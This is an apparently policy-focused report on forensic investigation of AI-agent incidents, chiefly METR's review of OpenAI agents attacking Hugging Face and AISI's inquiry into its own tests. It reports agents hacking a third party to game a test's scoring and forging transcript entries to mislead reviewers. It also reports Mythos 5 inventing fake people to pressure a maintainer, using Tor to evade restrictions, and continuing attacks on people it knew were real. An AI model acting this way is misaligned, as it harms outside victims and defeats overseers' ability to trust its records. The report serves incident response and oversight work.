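Investigators who obtain the logs still have to read them, and a large incident can produce more text than a team could read in a year. Two investigations in the summer of 2026 illustrate this work. In one, OpenAI let three outside researchers examine its records of the Hugging Face intrusion. In the other, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined attacks that agents had made during its own tests.

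### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000.

OpenAI chose the period the reviewers could study, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions the agents had, and whether the agents tried to hide their actions. The reviewers did not examine whether the agents attacked anyone besides Hugging Face, or how well OpenAI handled the incident. The period also ended six days before OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm about agents in its own network. The review could therefore help establish which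 models were responsible, but not whether the threat was over.

OpenAI could remove any information from the published report that wasn't already public. The reviewers could say whether they thought an omission mattered, and they report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the omissions they marked. OpenAI also limited the published report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version has more than 100. METR admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting reviewers affected some drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its findings, but the wording may be gentler than a government inspector's would have been.

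The reviewers had a copy of the main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. They also had about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs, including the agents' written reasoning. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, picked by OpenAI in a search for signs of the intrusion. After the reviewers pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI gave them an overlapping set of 1,196, found with a simpler search for runs that had used the board. The reviewers then expanded and revised their report considerably.

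Other investigators would do well to ask for the broader selection at the start, because a search for known signs of an attack can miss agents that took part in other ways. In this case, the investigators received it on the third visit, which began 25 days after OpenAI announced its role.

To estimate how much was still missing, the reviewers picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the run that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts came from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but captured only a little over 90% of that activity because most transcripts had gaps. If the second figure depends on that sample alone, it could be off by about six percentage points. Some gaps appeared when an agent's computing environment reset and wiped its recent history, and some transcripts stopped early. The copy of the board also leaves out a small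 share of the agents' messages and files, which they exchanged elsewhere.

The transcripts included approximate start and end times for each run, but no times for individual actions. The reviewers estimated the action times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. A victim matching the transcripts to its own logs would have to allow for some error.

### What the reviewers could verify

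The review found, with fair confidence, that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on OpenAI's unreleased prototype and about 5% on GPT‑5.6 Sol, although a few could have used something else. Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The transcripts support Hugging Face's statement that it cut the agents off on 13 July.

The reviewers could hardly have inferred the agents' motive from Hugging Face's logs. Many agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, so they looked for a way to cheat that the test's automatic scoring would accept. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and less to steal the answers.

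The reviewers could not run the prototype because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the reviewers from replaying parts of the attack, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. They also couldn't prompt the prototype to check that it behaved like the agents in the transcripts, so they presumably relied on OpenAI to say which model had produced each transcript.

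The reviewers also had to consider whether the agents had tampered with the records. The agents wrongly believed that the scoring system would read their transcripts, and some worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one that had run. The reviewers found such false entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All were small, obvious tests, but the AI classifier that searched for them missed several, including some by the agent that had started the message board, and a more skilful forgery would be harder to notice.

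METR argues that if any agent had managed to erase the evidence of its own tampering, the reviewers would have expected to see some moderately skilled attempts too. This argument is reasonable for the period they studied, but less reassuring about the board, because agents had gained administrator access to the system it was on by the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July. The reviewers saw agents try and fail to delete messages, and they think it unlikely that anyone altered the copy in a way that matters. An earlier copy, kept where the agents couldn't reach it, would have settled the question.

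The reviewers mostly had to trust OpenAI's attestation that it had not itself removed anything from the transcripts, though they noticed no sign that it had.

### Using AI agents to read the logs

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the reviewers had agents running on GPT‑5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to check. One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

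The reading agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The first reading agent didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the reviewers asked a second one to check, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since other agents on the message board had approved the change.

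GPT‑5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had deliberately misled the reviewers, although they found no specific case of this. Having another developer's model read the material as well would have been a useful check, and the US practices of October 2026 recommend it. Three people could not have read this material in six days without AI.

The reviewers also needed a lot of computing power and a model that would read attack logs. OpenAI's safeguards initially hindered their work, much as commercial models' safeguards had blocked Hugging Face's analysts. OpenAI switched its safeguards off and raised the reviewers' limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. A government team with ordinary commercial accounts might spend its first day arranging similar access.

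### The UK institute's inquiry into its own tests

AISI's investigation was much faster because it already had the logs. In late July 2026, it ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two simulated networks on which agents practise hacking. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking so that the tests would show what the models could do.

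AISI's *Incident Report* says that on the morning of 28 July its security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They found that it had submitted malicious code to a real software project on GitHub. They stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

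Over the following hours and days, staff searched all 122 runs using automated scans and expert review. They found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT‑5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused.

The hour is counted from the alert, which came three days after the agents began acting on Saturday 25 July. AISI acknowledges that its general security monitoring caught the traffic afterwards and that the tests were not monitored as they ran. The agent used Tor to get round some of GitHub's restrictions. If it had used an ordinary connection, AISI might have taken longer to notice.

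AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October, its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that AISI had added live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and could resume most of its tests.

AISI knew which models were involved because it had started every run itself. It also knew the instructions, and could see that in some runs a mistake in them had led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. An outsider would have found it harder to tell the models apart, as in the Hugging Face intrusion. According to CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks*, OpenAI disclosed that GPT‑5.6 Sol had reused GitHub access tokens that another agent had left behind.

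The institute was investigating its own mistake, so outside confirmation would be valuable, and it planned a review by METR. But the institute had less reason than a developer to exaggerate what the models had done. Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new tools. That is harder to believe because a government body found similar behaviour in its own tests.

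Unlike the reviewers at OpenAI, AISI could still use the main model afterwards. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes experiments in which AISI gave Mythos 5 a summary of what it had done, edited to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The model continued its attacks about as often as before. It sometimes agreed that an attack would be harmful and then carried it out. As in Anthropic's experiments on the same model, investigators would have learned little about what it would do next by asking it what it thought.

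Anthropic told reporters that its internal systems would have flagged this behaviour immediately. That claim would be worth testing on AISI's transcripts, because one of Anthropic's monitors missed a lot when the company replayed the PyPI incident.

### The same attack from outside

If a stranger had been running the agent, AISI would have started without the logs or the model's name. The maintainer could have shown AISI the code and the messages from the invented people. GitHub could have provided account records, but Tor would have hidden the source address of some of the traffic. People might not have suspected an AI system, since humans also submit malicious code under false names.

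AISI could have compared the messages with samples from known models, but it would probably have done better to send the exact text and times to the main vendors and ask them to search. In the real case, Anthropic's search would presumably have led to AISI's own account.

### Six capacities a government would need

The table lists what AISI, the US government's testing centre and the cyber agencies have shown they can do. The US centre, part of NIST, is called CAISSI, apparently the new name for what *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) calls CAISI. Security agencies often don't disclose what capabilities they have, so a body marked "unclear" for a capability may still have it.

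| Capacity | AISI | CAISSI | Cyber agencies and police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference data on current models | Regularly tests frontier models, seven of them in the July exercise | Has tested frontier models and their safeguards | Unclear |
| Tools for fingerprint tests | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Staff on call | Responded to its own alert within minutes on a Tuesday morning | Unclear | Incidents are the cyber agencies' normal work |
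| Secure access to logs | Full access to those of its own tests | Companies may share details voluntarily | Police can get vendors' records through legal orders |
| Agreed contacts at vendors | Works with Anthropic and OpenAI | A named recipient of voluntary reports | CISA and the NSA also receive reports |
| Authority to ask | Has access to models by voluntary agreement | Its incident practices are voluntary | Police can compel vendors, usually with a court's approval |

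AISI and CAISSI are well placed to collect reference data, which are recent samples of each model's writing and behaviour. AISI tests models before release and with some safeguards off, and ExecutiveGov reports that CAISSI has run secure tests of frontier models. Outside researchers rarely get such access. Even so, the two bodies' collections would probably have omitted the prototype that attacked Hugging Face.

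Published research includes tools for fingerprint tests, and some need few resources to run. In July, AISI scanned for harmful actions by models it had already identified, which is a different task. It could test the published methods on the same 122 runs by removing the models' names and checking whether a method recovers them. Always guessing Mythos 5 would be right 35% of the time, so a useful tool would have to do much better.

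Some forensic problems remain even with good tools. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that NIST's May 2026 workshop on AI incidents identified the difficulty of reproducing an incident when an AI system may respond differently under similar conditions. An investigator therefore can't rule out a suspected model just because it fails to repeat an attack when asked.

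On-call staff matter because agents also run at weekends. AISI responded quickly on a Tuesday morning, but that doesn't establish who would have answered the previous Saturday, when the agents began. Australia's experience with the Medicare email is a warning about this. The workload might be modest at first. In TechRadar, the Mitiga executive counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent behaviour that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026, and says about half of the incidents reached someone outside the company. If that share applies to the 30, about one incident a week reached an outsider. His wider count is over 80, and neither figure includes criminals' agents.

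The METR agreement is a reasonable starting point for access to logs. Under it, investigators work at the company, which supplies the data and the computing power. But the two sides reached it eight days after OpenAI announced its role, which is too slow for triage. A government could negotiate such terms with the main developers in advance. It should insist on choosing which dates to examine, and on seeing the logs from any period in which agents were still active.

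Contacts at vendors are easier to arrange than anything else in the table. AISI already knows people to call at Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub because it worked with them on its own incident. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes continuing exchanges between companies and governments from formal reports that a company sends to an authority. The county with the fake pension adviser needs a different arrangement that lets it put one question to several companies and get an answer the same afternoon.

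Participants in the NIST workshop wanted contracts to state a vendor's duty to notify customers of incidents. A government that buys AI services could add a clause requiring the vendor to provide a phone number that someone answers at night. With these numbers, an official could have called each main developer on 16 July 2026 and asked it to check its own tests. OpenAI might then have looked before the alert on 19 July.

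The legal authority to demand records is the hardest capacity to combine with the others. The bodies that know most about models rely on companies to cooperate voluntarily, while the police can compel a vendor but may not know which records to request. It would help if AISI drafted the technical request and the police or a prosecutor issued it. AISI might have reservations, because developers could become less willing to give it early access to models if they thought it was also gathering evidence against them.

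The United States has started on some of this. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the country to build up its ability to respond to AI incidents, and the voluntary practices for developers came 15 months later. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes what NIST plans next, including possible updates to its advice on keeping logs and a review of how organisations share technical evidence. NIST may also split its main incident-response guide into two parts, one for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and the other for misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions, though an incident like Hugging Face's would fall under both.

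### Choosing what to build first

Few governments could afford every capacity that might be useful. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, propose a way to set priorities without predicting which crisis will happen. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect varied scenarios of AI crises. The study has four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI and biological threats, and AI and cyberattacks. Within each class it looks for scenarios covering all eight combinations of three either/or features, such as whether anybody intended the harm.
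2. List what a government might have to do, with each capability defined as an action and a target, such as containing a deployed model. The study lists 65.
3. Rate each capability in each scenario. Raters decide whether the scenario calls for it, whether a competent government could provide it without preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They also score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3.
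4. Choose a rule for turning the ratings into priorities.

One rule favours capabilities that help in many scenarios without doing much damage. For each capability it counts the scenarios s that satisfy three conditions:

|{s : A and E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2}|

A means that the scenario calls for the capability, E is the capability's effectiveness, and X is the severity of its side effects. The table applies the rule to tracing an agent to a vendor's account, using invented scenarios and ratings.

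| Scenario | Called for? | E | X | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fake pension adviser uses a hosted model | Yes | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| A customer's faulty agent overloads a hospital's booking system | Yes | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| A criminal runs an open-weight model on private machines | Yes | 1 | 1 | No |
| Finding the account would mean reading thousands of strangers' conversations | Yes | 2 | 3 | No |

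Tracing would count in two of the four scenarios. A government that cared only about stopping the harm could drop the condition on side effects, and tracing would then count in three.

Mengesha and colleagues have rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Their own team did the rating, and they call the numbers illustrative. In this pilot, 12 of the 13 generally needed preparation before a crisis. Getting institutions to work together, at home and internationally, ranked near the top under most rules. The team recommends naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking which relationships with developers, vendors and allies already exist.

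According to the study, the reporting laws in California, New York and the EU assume an authority that can attribute, contain and repair whatever a company reports, but don't specify how it would do so. The study doesn't measure how well any government can attribute an incident. Its criticism of the laws is fair, but a developer that files a report can usually name the model already, so the authority's main task is to connect the report with victims who don't know whose agent harmed them.

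Mengesha and colleagues also suggest that an authority with only some of the necessary capabilities may effectively have none. That may be true of shutting down an AI system that has escaped its developer's control, where one missing power could make the rest useless. It seems too pessimistic for triage, because an official with no fingerprinting tools can still call the main vendors.

### Exercises in which officials practise

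Exercises are an inexpensive way to find out which capacities are missing. SecurityWeek reports that CISA organised one at a Microsoft building in Virginia with more than 50 AI experts from government and industry. They worked through an incident that threatened an AI system, looked for ways to share information about it and assessed their own procedures. In-Q-Tel runs an hour-long role-play called HAIWIRE, in which participants make decisions about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting.

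Both exercises start from an incident involving an AI system, so participants can practise the response but not deciding whether AI is involved. People in the NIST workshop recommended exercises based on failures of AI agents, and NIST may run some. A useful exercise could give officials the pension fund's logs on a Friday evening and have them decide whom to call, without telling them whether the intruder is an agent, a person or an ordinary automated program. Some rounds should involve no AI, like the failed Australian census, so that participants can wrongly blame AI as well as miss it. Real vendor staff should answer the telephone, because if an organiser plays the vendor, the exercise won't reveal that the number is out of date.

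### Whether existing forensics and private firms are enough

A sceptic could reasonably reply that governments need little of this capacity. Hugging Face expelled the agents without knowing whose they were. Private firms and volunteers did much of the investigative work in 2025 and 2026. For example, Unit 42 identified DeepSeek, and Transluce discovered the attempts on the Canadian archive. CERT-UA used ordinary malware analysis to identify the model behind LAMEHUG in only a week.

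Existing guidance may also apply more widely than it first appears. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, traces NIST's incident guidance back to 1991 and notes that AI can play several parts in an incident, such as the target or a tool that helps an attacker write better phishing messages. Robert Saul, who manages incident response for customers of Amazon's cloud business, calls the traditional framework proven in a workshop abstract that NIST (2026) published, but says each phase needs rethinking when somebody attacks a model or an agent. When the agent is the attacker, the victim's job changes less, because the victim still has to close the way in, replace the stolen passwords and save the logs.

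The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues gives this view some support. The gap between what a scenario requires and what a government could provide without preparation was 36% for cyberattacks and 62% for loss of control. These are rough figures from a few raters. It also isn't clear which figure applies to an incident like Hugging Face's, which was a cyberattack by agents that had escaped their developer's control.

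The sceptic is probably right about the victim's half of the evidence. A government that built its own laboratory to study break-ins would mostly duplicate what private companies already do well, and it could hire one of them to run fingerprint tests too. Private firms can help less with the vendor's half, because they can't compel a vendor to search its logs or to act on what it finds. They also choose which cases to pursue and often publish months later. METR saw OpenAI's records because OpenAI invited it, and a company with more to hide could choose not to invite anyone.

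A government could therefore start with a duty officer who has the vendors' after-hours phone numbers, a prosecutor who can sign a preservation request, and a standing contract with a forensic firm. On the first evening, these would probably help the retired teachers more than a national fingerprinting laboratory would.
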